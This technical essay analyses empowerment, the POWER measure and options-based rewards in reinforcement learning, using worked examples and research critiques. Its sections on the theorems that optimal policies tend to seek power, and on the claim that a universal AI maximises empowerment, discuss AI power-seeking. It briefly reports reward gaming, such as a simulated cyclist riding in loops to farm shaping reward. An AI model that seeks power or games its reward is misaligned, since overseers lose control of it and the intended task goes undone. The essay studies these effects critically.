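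Rewards can also be too rare to learn from. If an agent with five actions gets a reward only after one particular sequence of ten actions, random attempts succeed about once in 9.8 million tries. Until the first success, its learned values are the same everywhere and can't guide its choices. An options score can still distinguish a dead end from a crossroads. But once the agent has learned accurate values, the score is no longer needed, and keeping it brings back the error at door B.

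### Keeping options open on the way to a goal

Most agents have a goal and some doubt about whether it will last. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, combined the two by asking how much empowerment an agent can have while still doing reasonably well at its task. They kept the definition of empowerment and added a condition:

E = max over p(a) of I(A;S′), subject to Σ p(a) Q(s,a) ≥ Q̄(s).

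Q(s,a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the action sequence a from state s and acts optimally afterwards. The agent may spread its probability over many sequences as long as their average Q(s,a) is at least Q̄(s), the lowest average the designer will accept for the task.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani calculated the result by changing one step of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, so that both a high Q and distinctive results make a sequence more probable. A weight μ sets how much Q matters. At μ = 0 the result is ordinary empowerment, and at a very large μ the agent pursues only its goal.

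They tested this in grid worlds where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. Moves went as intended 80% of the time and slipped sideways otherwise. In a 9 × 9 grid with walls, the agent's two-step empowerment averaged 1.93 bits when it ignored the goal, but its expected reward fell by 1.78, equivalent to nearly two extra steps. As μ rose, both the empowerment and the lost reward fell towards zero. An agent taking the quickest route to the goal has few options because few action sequences lie on a shortest route. It kept some options where two perpendicular moves were about equally good.

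Q understates the penalty for some of the behaviour seen in the experiments. In a 12 × 12 grid, the shortest way to the goal went through a narrow tunnel. With a four-step horizon and μ = 0.03, the agent stopped at the entrance. At 0.04 it stopped one cell in, and it reached the goal only at a higher setting, 0.17. Q is calculated as if the agent will act optimally after its four steps, so it includes only the penalty for a short delay, but an agent that stops permanently incurs a penalty of 1 on every step for as long as the run lasts. Catenacci Volpi and Polani tried to remove this inconsistency by recalculating Q from what the agent actually did, but the results oscillated without settling.

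They interpret the stopping as caution about a goal that may change, and they tested that idea in a larger grid. A direct agent took the tunnel, while a cautious agent took a longer, more open route around it. After five to eight steps the goal jumped to a random place, and each agent headed for the new one. Over 10,000 simulations, the cautious agent did no worse than the direct one and perhaps slightly better. This result is weak, particularly since the comparison counted only the reward collected after the goal moved and ignored any reward lost to the detour before then. The direct agent was also optimal only for a world in which goals stay put. A value function that included the chance of a move would have accounted for the tradeoff between the tunnel and the detour without a separate score for options.

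A further experiment offered two goals. The route to one crossed cells with a step penalty of 1.5 instead of 1, and the route to the other crossed cells where the agent slipped 20% of the time instead of 1%. At μ = 10.2 the agent took the slippery route, as an optimal agent would. At μ = 6.7 it took the route with the higher penalty to keep control of its movements. Both times it first went up the middle of the grid and delayed choosing until the routes separated.

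Catenacci Volpi and Polani call this delayed commitment. The agent knew both goals and both routes from the start, and on the way up it learned only whether it had slipped. This is close to door B with the prizes hidden, where keeping two options open adds nothing. Delaying would help if the agent could learn something new about the goals before the fork.

### POWER: the average over possible goals

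Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues took a different approach in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They measured what a state is worth to an agent that might have any of a range of goals. Let R be a reward function, which gives a reward for each state, and let V*(s) be the most an agent with that reward function could expect from state s, with discount factor γ. Then

POWER(s) = E[ (1 − γ)/γ × (V*(s) − R(s)) ],

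where the average E runs over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step.

Suppose each of the delivery robot's six places has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state's value to an impatient robot, with γ close to 0, depends only on the best place it can reach from there in one step, while its value to a patient robot, with γ close to 1, depends on the best place it can ever reach and stay in.

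| POWER of the robot's position | Impatient robot | Patient robot |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Cupboard | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Cupboard, latched | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The pattern resembles the count of places within reach, but the latched cupboard scores 0.50 instead of zero. A robot with no choices left may still be in a place that gives it reward, which POWER takes into account and empowerment does not.

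POWER also assumes that the agent knows its goal by the time it acts, since V* is the value an optimal agent achieves for a given reward function. This assumption corresponds to door B with the prizes visible. If the robot had to act without finding out which rewards applied, it could only choose using average rewards, and all three positions would score 0.50.

Turner and colleagues' theorems concern how many goals favour each action. Suppose the robot is at the fork and only one of the six places gives a reward, of 10 a step. An optimal robot goes west if that place is the cupboard, stays where it is if it is the fork, and goes east if it is any of the other four. The general result applies when the options after one action contain a copy of all the options after another. Among all the versions of a reward function made by swapping rewards between states, at least as many favour the action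 with more options as favour the other, both in POWER and in what an optimal agent does. A related theorem for very patient agents compares the sets of states, or repeating loops of states, in which they could end up.

The proofs assume a finite world that the agent observes fully, an optimal policy, and the symmetry between the two sets of options. A trained system may satisfy none of these conditions. Counting versions of a reward function also does not show which version an agent is likely to have.

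### Having influence and getting what one wants

POWER measures whether an agent could reach its goals, while empowerment measures how much its actions affect what happens. The two measures can rank a pair of faulty light switches differently. The switch with the loose contact leaves the lamp wrongly on or off one time in ten. The other works eight times in ten and makes the lamp flicker otherwise. Someone who wants the lamp on or off should choose the first, which succeeds 90% of the time rather than 80%. Yet its capacity is 0.53 bits, compared with 0.80 for the flickering switch. A flicker shows that the attempt failed, but a lamp that is wrongly on looks the same as one that is meant to be on, so it carries less information about the switch's position.

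*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* works out how far the two can drift apart. In its setting, a robot influences what a person's actions do but does not know which of N goals the person has. The paper places a third quantity between ability and influence. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the course of events, or how much an observer would learn about the goal by watching. The quantities form a chain:

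floor set by ability ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment.

Ability here means the chance that the person would attain each goal if they pursued it. If that chance is high, an observer can usually identify the goal from the outcome, so revelation cannot be low. The goal can affect events only through the person's actions, so revelation cannot exceed the influence of those actions.

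None of these guarantees holds in reverse. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps, and the robot can connect the controls either to seven switches unrelated to any goal or to the goals themselves. With the switches, the person can flip one or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible sequences of events and an empowerment of 9 bits. With the goals, the person can bring about one of four results at one of three times, or none at all, which gives 13 sequences and 3.70 bits. Empowerment is higher with the switches, even though they don't let the person attain any goal and the other arrangement makes all four attainable.

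Revelation doesn't measure whether a person achieves the goal they intended. Suppose there are two goals, and the controls achieve the intended one 90% of the time and visibly fail otherwise. Revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires so that each goal's controls produce the other result, revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the success rate of a person who carries on as before falls to zero. Someone who noticed the swap could compensate for it, so the example matters most for an assistant that rearranges controls, or for an agent that is wrong about what its own actions do.

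A critic in the discussion under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* imagined an extreme version, a box that encrypts a person's actions and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous influence but almost no chance of getting a universe worth having.

In less contrived environments, the scores agree fairly well. *Goal Revelation* simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, where the agent took one of eight actions and got one of five results. The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest revelation in 57.8% of environments. With 50 states to choose from, chance agreement would be about 2%, although the paper compares the result to a coin flip. But neither of the two failures could occur in this simulation, because every possible result was somebody's goal and no wires were crossed.

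### Does long-range planning converge on empowerment?

Cannell thinks these differences shrink as agents look further ahead. According to *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals in realistic environments merge into a "convergent golden path", which empowerment estimates directly. Cannell also says that as the discount factor approaches 1, planning to maximise an empowerment-like function P leads to approximately the same actions as planning to maximise the agent's true value V, for a wide class of V.

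The robot's corridor is a counterexample to the limit as it stands. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the kitchen and nothing elsewhere. At any discount factor, a robot at the junction should go to the kitchen and stay there. A robot that maximises one-step empowerment stays at the junction instead, because it can reach five places from there in one step but only two from the kitchen. It therefore misses a total discounted reward of 10 with a discount factor of 0.9, and 100 with 0.99, so the gap widens as the discount factor rises. Lengthening the empowerment horizon to three steps does not help, because all six places then score the same and the robot has no reason to go anywhere.

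Many plans converge only in their first steps. A robot at the fork goes east for any of four goals, and the plans separate only at the junction. Cannell similarly argues that the plans of selfish and altruistic AI would look alike at first and diverge later. Cannell accepts that the convergence fails for an agent that wants to die, and describes empowerment as a good approximation only for the long-term part of what people value.

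A second argument for the claim rests on uncertainty. Human values change, so errors in predicting them accumulate. According to Cannell, accounting for this correctly leads to a maximally spread-out distribution over future goals, and maximising empowerment is equivalent to serving that distribution. But uncertainty about future goals makes options valuable only if the agent learns its goal in time to use them. In the two-door example, an agent that never learns its goal should act on the average over its possible goals, and the extra prize behind door B adds nothing.

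If the agent learns its goal in time to act on it, Cannell is right in the special case where the agent will receive one of N equally likely and equally valuable goals, each goal is a single outcome, and every action has only one possible result. The agent's chance of success from a state is then the number of outcomes it can reach from there, divided by N. Empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes, so both measures rank states in the same order.

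Small changes make empowerment and the value function disagree. If some goals matter more than others, counting outcomes gives the wrong value. Unreliable actions can reverse the ranking of states, as with the two switches, and so can a gamble between safe states. Suppose the agent can move to a state with 4 reachable outcomes, or toss a coin between one with 8 and one with 1. The coin toss gives it a better chance of success, because it averages 4.5 reachable outcomes. But its average empowerment is only 1.5 bits, against 2 for the certain move, so an empowerment maximiser chooses the certain move.

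A reader of the exchange between Cannell and Byrnes asked where anyone had proved the convergence, and whether Turner and colleagues had done so. Their POWER theorems do not prove it. The theorems use a different measure, and they show that at least half the versions of a reward function favour keeping more options, so many may not. They do not show that an agent could replace its own goal with POWER, let alone empowerment, and still act well. They also assume a known world and an optimal agent, so they do not account for accumulating uncertainty. Cannell mentions working out more mathematics after writing the post, but the post and its discussion contain only the limit formula, without a derivation.

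### The claim about universal AI

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) gives a derivation for the theoretically most capable agent. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which no computer could run, considers every computable world it might be in, weights each by its experience, and plans through all possible courses of action. Self-AIXI is a variant that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through all of them.

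Their argument concerns an estimate of empowerment. Mutual information depends on how well one could work out the agent's actions from what happened afterwards. A program that has to learn this inference will make errors, and its estimate comes out as

variational empowerment = I − D,

where I is the true mutual information and D, which is never negative, measures the error. Hayashi and Takahashi equate D with the difference between Self-AIXI's prediction of its own actions and the optimal policy. As Self-AIXI learns, they argue, this difference goes to zero, so variational empowerment reaches its maximum. They conclude that an ideal agent would seek power for its own sake as well as for the reward it brings.

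But when D goes to zero, the estimate becomes accurate and I does not have to change. For example, an agent at a light switch with a cut wire may learn to predict its own flips perfectly, but the lamp will stay dark. Its empowerment is zero both before and after it learns, and the argument does not show that the agent will move to a working switch.

Equating the two differences is also doubtful. Empowerment requires guessing past actions from their results, whereas Self-AIXI predicts its next action from what came before. With the cut wire, that prediction can be perfect even though the lamp gives no clue about past actions. Also, I is the information produced by the optimal policy here, which can be far below the maximum over all patterns of use that defines empowerment. Finally, Hayashi and Takahashi add an explicit penalty for D with an adjustable weight, which is zero in the original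 version of Self-AIXI.

They report no experiments but give an example in which an agent chooses between a region with many possible actions and one with few, and both give the same reward in the short term. They suggest that an agent that seeks only reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment would prefer the region with more actions. An agent that looked only at the short term might be indifferent, but AIXI plans further ahead. If the extra actions are likely to lead to more reward, AIXI already assigns that region a higher value, just as door B had a value of 7.5 before anyone added a bonus.

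## How does a planner's score become part of a value function?

AIXI can calculate every value from scratch because it has unlimited time and computing power. A cat with a dog running at it has about a second, so to choose a move by the options it leaves open, the cat has to do most of the calculation before the chase and store the result.

### Cannell's five-part agent

In the exchange with Byrnes, Cannell described a basic model of intelligence meant to cover animals, people and AI. It has five parts:

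- a world model, which learns mostly by predicting what the agent will sense next
- a planner, which uses the world model to sample important courses of events
- a utility function, which rates those courses
- a value function, which gives an immediate estimate of the discounted future utility of each action the agent could take now
- an action function, which picks actions with high values.

In this model, the planner exists to train the value function. Cannell thinks the utility function mostly estimates empowerment and how much the agent stands to learn, with some innate preferences added. A score for open options therefore enters through the utility function, the planner adds it up over imagined futures, and the value function stores the total.

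Some stored values can be innate. Newborn rodents avoid birdlike shadows, and Cannell attributes this to values present at birth. Byrnes objected to treating every innate behaviour this way. He imagined a robot with a learning system and separate firmware that takes over when the battery is nearly empty and drives the robot to its charger. The robot's value function may contain nothing about the charger, even though an observer might conclude that the robot values it.

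### The cat, the dog and the table

Cannell's main example is a young cat and a young dog that live together. The dog chases the cat and pins it to the floor if it catches it. Early on, the cat was about as likely to attack as the dog, but it learned that it nearly always lost. According to Cannell, the cat's planner gave a low value to being pinned, mostly because the cat had no options there, and the value function then lowered its estimates for that state and the states leading to it.

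Later the cat enters a room and sees the dog on the far side. It could hide behind the couch, or run to the middle and then jump on either the table or the couch. Cannell suggests that the cat runs to the middle partly because this leaves two escapes open. A cat that simply disliked being held down might do the same, so the story illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show that real cats use it.

Some invented numbers show how the mechanism works. Suppose the options score is 3 in the doorway, 1 in the corner, 2 on the table and 0 under the dog, and the cat collects the score of its current state at every step. The dog can't reach the table and never lets go of a cat it has caught. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are:

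| State | What happens next | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned | the cat stays pinned | 0 |
| Corner | the dog pins the cat | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |
| Table | the cat stays on the table | 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20 |
| Doorway | the cat runs to the corner | 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 |
| Doorway | the cat runs to the table | 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21 |

The doorway has the highest score of any state, but the cat can't remain there because the dog is coming. A cat that compared only current scores would stay, collect a score of 3 and end up pinned.

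### How the stored values change

A common way to learn such values is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton described in 1988. After each step, the agent compares its stored value for the state it has left with what it has just learned:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ].

Here r is the reward for the step (for the cat, the options score of state s), γ is the discount factor, and s′ is the next state. The bracket is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a new one that includes the reward. The learning rate η determines how much of the gap the agent closes.

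Suppose the cat has known the room in calmer times, so its stored values for the doorway and the corner are both 10. It knows that being pinned is worth 0. If it runs from the doorway to the corner in every chase and has a learning rate of 0.5, its values change like this:

| Chases so far | Doorway | Corner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

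After the first chase, the doorway's value has gone up, because the cat updated it on reaching the corner, before learning that the corner was a trap. The trap's effect on the values moves back one state per chase, and the values settle after about ten chases.

A planner can shorten this process by applying the same rule to imagined chases. Sutton's Dyna programs of the early 1990s mixed real and imagined steps. The cat can also use imagined steps to learn about a table it has never used. If the table's stored value starts at 10 too, it reaches 15 after 14 imagined steps and keeps rising towards 20. The table already ranks above the corner after one real chase, so the cat does not have to wait for the exact figure.

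The stored values become outdated when the dog leaves. Suppose that the options scores stay the same, although the corner's score would probably rise with nobody blocking the way out, and that the cat remains wherever it goes:

| From the doorway, the cat | Value with the dog there | Value with the dog gone |
|---|---|---|
| stays | 3 | 30 |
| runs to the corner | 3.9 | 12 |
| runs to the table | 21 | 21 |

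A cat that acts on the old values still jumps on the table. It expects 21 and gets 21, so the temporal-difference error is zero and its values don't change, even though staying in the doorway would be worth 30. To correct the mistake, the cat has to try staying there, or its planner has to re-evaluate the doorway using a world model in which the dog is gone. The opposite mistake is worse. If the dog returns after the cat has learned the new values, the cat stays in the doorway and gets 3 instead of 21, a loss of 18 rather than 9.

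### A state's score and the total over time

The doorway's 3 is the score of a single state, while its 21 is a total over the future. Empowerment, like the 3, is a score of a single state, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) point out in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* that it has no recursive form. A program can calculate the doorway's value from the table's value, but it has to calculate each state's empowerment from scratch because it cannot derive it from the empowerment of neighbouring states.

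Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared empowerment with the maximum occupancy principle, whose values build on one another, unlike empowerment's. They used a 5 × 5 grid with food in two opposite corners, eight steps apart. The empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead, so it could not see from one food source to the other. A ten-step horizon would have taken too much computation. After about 250 rounds of updating, the occupancy agent's values took account of roughly the next 100 steps. It kept moving between the two food sources, while the empowerment agent explored only around one.

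A value function can extend a short-sighted score by adding it up over time. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) does this with one-step empowerment in a grid world. The totals were high where the agent could later reach many places and low near corners and dead ends, much like a map of empowerment over several steps.

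However, the sum of one-step empowerment scores can differ from the empowerment over several steps. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes an agent that takes two actions, each 0 or 1. After the first, it always sees 0. After the second, it sees 1 if the two actions differed and 0 if they were the same. If the first action was random, an observer who knows only the second cannot predict the result, so each step scores 0 bits. But the two actions together determine the result, so the two-step empowerment is 1 bit. The sum leaves out this bit unless the agent's state records its first action.

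The sum can also be too high. A lamp with a working switch has an empowerment of 1 bit at any horizon, because it can only end up on or off. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that collects 1 bit at every step gets a total of 10 bits, since the sum counts the same choice each time. Belikov warns that an agent with this kind of reward can get stuck playing with a controllable object that has many settings.

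### Using control and seeking it

Empowerment is already a maximum, so, as Belikov notes, nobody can literally optimise it. Training an agent "to maximise empowerment" can mean training a policy either to make full use of the control available in a state or to move to states that offer more control. Leibfried and colleagues make the same distinction.

Suppose a robot is beside a light switch, and a panel down the corridor lets it set eight lamps in a single action. A robot that has learned to use its control flips the nearby switch at random and gets 1 bit per step, while one that has learned to seek control goes to the panel, which offers 8 bits, and may then stand there without touching it. The cat on the table is seeking control, whereas a cat trained to use its control would jump about at random.

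This difference matters when the agent also has a job to do. The agent has to vary its actions to use its full control, and some of those actions will be bad for the job. Seeking control may mean taking a detour, but the agent can then act as predictably as the job requires.

### Adding the score to a task

The simplest way to combine an options score with a task is to add it to the task's reward. The delivery robot at the junction gets 10 for reaching the charging dock, where the run ends. The junction's one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the robot also gets this score for every step it begins at the junction, going to the dock is worth 2.32 + 10 = 12.3. Staying at the junction forever is worth 2.32 / (1 − 0.9) = 23.2, so the robot never goes to the dock.

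A smaller bonus would solve the problem here, but the designer has to know how small to make it. The robot goes to the dock if the designer multiplies the score by less than about 0.48. With a discount factor of 0.99, that limit falls to about 0.04, because the robot gives more weight to bonuses it could collect later. Even a bonus too small to cause endless waiting can double-count options that the values already include, as it did at door B.

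Bonuses have caused such trouble in practice. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported in 1998 that a simulated cyclist that they rewarded for progress towards its goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward. They gave a form that avoids them, known as potential-based shaping:

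F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number, such as its options score, and is zero where a run ends. The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over several steps, each gain cancels against the loss that follows it:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = −Φ(s₀).

Shaping does not change which course of action is best, because every course of action from the same starting state receives the same total shaping reward. At the junction, going to the dock brings a shaping reward of −2.32. Staying brings 0.9 × 2.32 − 2.32 = −0.232 per step, which with discounting also adds up to −2.32, so the dock keeps its advantage of 10.

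Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other kind of addition is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended their result to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies.

Shaping does change how the agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent given shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent that gets no shaping rewards but starts with its action values set to the potential. When the options score is the potential, it serves as a first guess at the value function, and experience gradually replaces that guess. In Cannell's model, knowledge present in the value function at birth would play the same role.

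A good first guess at the value function may not speed up learning much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary shaping with potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based version learned only marginally faster. But it was much less sensitive to the scale of the shaping rewards, which is useful when nobody knows the right weight for an options score.

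With potential-based shaping, the options score cannot serve as a goal for an agent without a task. If every task reward is zero, all courses of action from the same state have the same total, so the robot at the fork again has no reason to prefer the junction to the cupboard. This follows from the same property that protects the task when there is one.

### A joint equation for reward and control

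Leibfried and colleagues instead put both aims into the equation that defines the values:

V(s) = max over π and q of Σ π(a|s) { αR(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) [ β log (q(a|s′,s) / π(a|s)) + γV(s′) ] }.

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. R is the task reward, and α and β are the weights of reward and control. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action, and q(a|s′,s) is the probability inferred for that action after seeing the next state. The logarithm is large when an action was hard to predict beforehand but easy to identify afterwards. Its average is the mutual information between the action and the next state.

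Leibfried and colleagues proved that the equation has exactly one solution for the values. Their program finds it by repeatedly updating every state's value, using a version of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm for each update. With β = 0 the equation gives ordinary task values, and with α = 0 and β = 1 it gives one-step empowerment summed over time.

For any β above zero, the best policy under this equation can differ from the best policy for the task. For example, if an agent chooses once between two actions with different visible results, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, then with α = β = 1 it picks the better action only 73% of the time, because the equation also rewards the information that comes from varying its choice. With β = 0.1, it almost always picks the better one. If both actions led to the same next state, varying them would add no information, and the agent would always take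 the better one. Unlike the maximum occupancy principle, this equation doesn't reward pressing buttons that aren't connected to anything.

This equation trains the agent to use its control. Leibfried and colleagues also tried a version that seeks it, in which the program first learns the control scores without the task and then adds them to the task reward as a bonus. The three approaches differ in what they preserve:

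| Method | Preserves the best policy for the task? | Gives a preference when there is no task? |
|---|---|---|
| Added bonus | not in general | yes |
| Potential-based shaping | yes | no |
| Joint equation | guaranteed only if β = 0 | yes, if β is above 0 |

For simulated robots with too many states to list, Leibfried and colleagues replaced the stored table of values with neural networks. They trained the networks to reduce the squared gap between a prediction and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which extends the temporal-difference rule. The program can learn the task part from recorded steps. The control part depends on actions that the current policy might take now, and the recorded steps may not include the outcomes of those actions. The program therefore also learns a world model and uses the predicted next states to update the values.

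Both versions learned faster at first than the standard methods on three pendulum tasks. The joint equation also sped up early learning for a simulated four-legged robot, and the bonus helped a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. Neither version consistently beat soft actor-critic, the strongest of the three comparison methods. The main charts plot the best average performance so far, which hides any later decline, but Leibfried and colleagues also include the raw results.

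Leibfried and colleagues explain the mixed results by noting that a task may give high rewards in states that offer little control. In their grid world, for example, the goal was in the lower left corner, but the values for control alone were highest in the upper right. They suggest changing the balance between reward and control during learning, so that the options score would guide an inexperienced agent and have less influence as the agent learns.

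### Mobility in chess

Chess programs once had an options term that a person wrote in by hand. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed that a program look a few moves ahead and score the positions it reaches. His example of a scoring formula was

f = 200(K − K′) + 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′) − 0.5(D − D′ + S − S′ + I − I′) + 0.1(M − M′).

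The capital letters up to P count White's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and the primed letters count Black's. D, S and I count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses. M is mobility, the number of legal moves. In the formula, ten extra moves are worth as much as one extra pawn, a weight Shannon described as a rough estimate.

Counting moves helps, as in Othello, because the program stops searching long before the game ends. However, a useless move adds as much to the score as a winning one.

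DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, has no such term. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. Its planner, a tree search, uses both to choose moves, running 800 simulations per move during training. The network then learns to predict the planner's move probabilities and the game's result. The planner therefore trains the network's move probabilities directly, but it affects the value estimate only through the games it plays.

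In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether AlphaZero's network had learned human chess concepts. They compared it with Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose scoring function people wrote by hand. One part of that function compares the mobility of the two players' pieces. For each concept, they trained a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict Stockfish's score for it from the activity in one layer of the network. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on others. They repeated this for each layer and for many stages of AlphaZero's training.

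Many concepts became easier to predict during training, often starting around step 32,000 of a million. The probes eventually explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score across positions. McGrath and colleagues also ran probes on the raw board position and on random numbers, to check that the results reflected something the network had computed.

In a separate test, they used the concept scores to predict AlphaZero's value estimate. Early in training, that estimate depended mostly on which pieces each side had. Mobility and king safety became important predictors only relatively late. A value function can therefore learn to give higher scores to positions with more mobility, even if it is trained only to predict wins and losses.

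This agrees with the argument that accurate values already include the worth of options, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero calculates mobility. Mobile positions tend to be good, so any accurate judge of chess would tend to rate them highly. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation and that the network may represent something else that usually accompanies the concept. Researchers could try to settle the question by changing the network's internal activity, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this might push the network into a state that never occurs in normal play.

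*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that do not appear in human games, and had four top grandmasters study them. It also found that AlphaZero and people play with different aims, because AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions assuming optimal play. For a perfect player, a position with one winning move is worth as much as a position with ten, but a person who might overlook the one winning move has good reason to prefer the position with ten. The value of extra options therefore depends on who is playing.

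## What must an agent know to score its options?

A chess program has an exact model of what every legal move does, but most agents have to score their options with a world model that is incomplete and partly wrong. Klyubin and colleagues expected this to be manageable because empowerment is local and needs no global knowledge. Byrnes, however, told Cannell that working out what is empowering is not a local calculation.

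### What "local" means

The claim has taken several forms since 2005. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, used "local" to mean a limited horizon. A state's score depends only on what the agent could bring about within the next few steps, so the agent gets quick feedback about where it is now. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, wrote that an agent needs to know only the local dynamics, meaning what its actions do around its current state. They added that, ideally, the information the agent can acquire by itself should be enough.

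All of these versions limit how far the agent's knowledge has to reach, but they don't make that knowledge easy to get. For example, the latch on the delivery robot's cupboard is only one step from the fork, but it isn't on the robot's floor plan.

### Whether to carry a lock pick

Byrnes imagined deciding one morning whether to carry a lock pick set. The picks would help with a locked door, but they add weight and would look suspicious in a police search. Byrnes thought carrying them might be empowering in a city and was probably disempowering on a remote mountain.

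Some invented numbers show what the decision depends on. Suppose a person who is free to move in the afternoon can go to any of eight places, which gives an empowerment of 3 bits. Someone who is locked out without a pick can't go anywhere and has 0 bits. So does someone whom the police frisk and arrest for carrying one. A pick opens every lock, a frisk does no harm to a person without a pick, and the two events never happen on the same day. If q is the chance of a lock-out and f the chance of a frisk, the average scores are

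without the pick: 3 × (1 − q)
with the pick: 3 × (1 − f).

Carrying the pick pays only if a frisk is less likely than a lock-out.

| Where the person spends the afternoon | Chance of a lock-out | Chance of a frisk | Score without the pick | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet city | 5% | 1% | 2.85 | 2.97 |
| City with many police checks | 5% | 10% | 2.85 | 2.70 |
| Remote mountain | 0% | 0% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

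On the mountain, carrying the pick lowers the score to log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, if the extra weight puts one of the eight places out of reach.

A short horizon doesn't help, because if the calculation stops at breakfast, the person can reach the same places with or without the pick, and the two choices tie. Extending the horizon to the afternoon makes the score depend on facts about doors and policing that nobody could learn by examining the pick. The formula is the same everywhere, as Klyubin and colleagues claimed, but its result varies with the surroundings.

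However, the person in the example only has to judge which of two events is more likely, not foresee the afternoon. Byrnes conceded that an adult might make an intelligent guess about this, but doubted that a newborn could.

Some choices need even less knowledge. Salge and colleagues begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew, and note that people say yes without imagining their lives with and without one. A corkscrew in a drawer rarely removes an option, so owning one is at least as good as not owning one in nearly every possible future. The lock pick is harder to judge because it can remove options as well as add them.

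### What the agent believes

Cannell replies that an agent estimates its empowerment from whatever it currently knows. This answers the objection that the theory requires omniscience, because any agent that can predict something about the effects of its actions can compute some score.

The score may still be wrong. Suppose a visitor to the city that has many police checks knows about the locks but has never heard of the frisks. The visitor estimates 3 bits with the pick and 2.85 without it, so takes the pick. The correct figure with the pick is 2.70 bits.

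Byrnes then distinguished two ways of predicting what an agent with a drive for empowerment will do. One is to check whether an action is actually empowering. Carrying the pick isn't, so this method predicts that the visitor will leave it at home. The other is to check whether the agent has come to believe, explicitly or implicitly, that the action is empowering. This method correctly predicts that the visitor will carry the pick. Byrnes considered only the second valid, and had the "possibly false" impression that Cannell sometimes relied on the first.

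Cannell's own reply requires the second form. If an agent's estimates depend on what it knows, an observer has to find out what it knows to predict its behaviour. Anyone who explains a behaviour by empowerment therefore has to show more than that the behaviour keeps options open. They also have to explain how the agent could have learned this, or else attribute the behaviour to something other than an estimate, such as a fixed habit selected by evolution.

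### Objective and subjective empowerment

A recent paper gives names to the two quantities that Byrnes separated. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, start from the table of probabilities p(o|a), which gives the chance of each observation o after each action a. If the table describes the real environment, its capacity is the agent's objective empowerment. If it describes what the agent believes about the environment, the capacity is its subjective empowerment. For an agent at a light switch, the two can come apart in either direction:

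| The wiring | The agent believes that | Subjective empowerment | Objective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | it works | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| is cut | it works | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| works | it is cut | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| works in reverse | it works normally | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Wilson and colleagues say that subjective empowerment approaches objective empowerment as the agent's beliefs become more accurate. But the two can also match when the beliefs are wrong, as the last row shows. If an agent consistently mixes up which action leads to which result, its score stays the same, just as goal revelation did when the wires were swapped.

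Potential empowerment, the usual kind, assumes that the agent could use its actions in any pattern. Actual empowerment takes into account that the agent's preferences limit how it will use them. Wilson and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from Polani. A football player with the ball can send it in many directions and so has high potential empowerment. In front of an open goal, the player's actual empowerment is lower, because a player who wants to score will send the ball in only one of those directions.

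Ideally, they say, one would use true empowerment, which is what the agent can actually do. It would have to account for both the agent's mistaken beliefs and the limits its goals place on its choices. They have no way to calculate it, so they use subjective potential empowerment.

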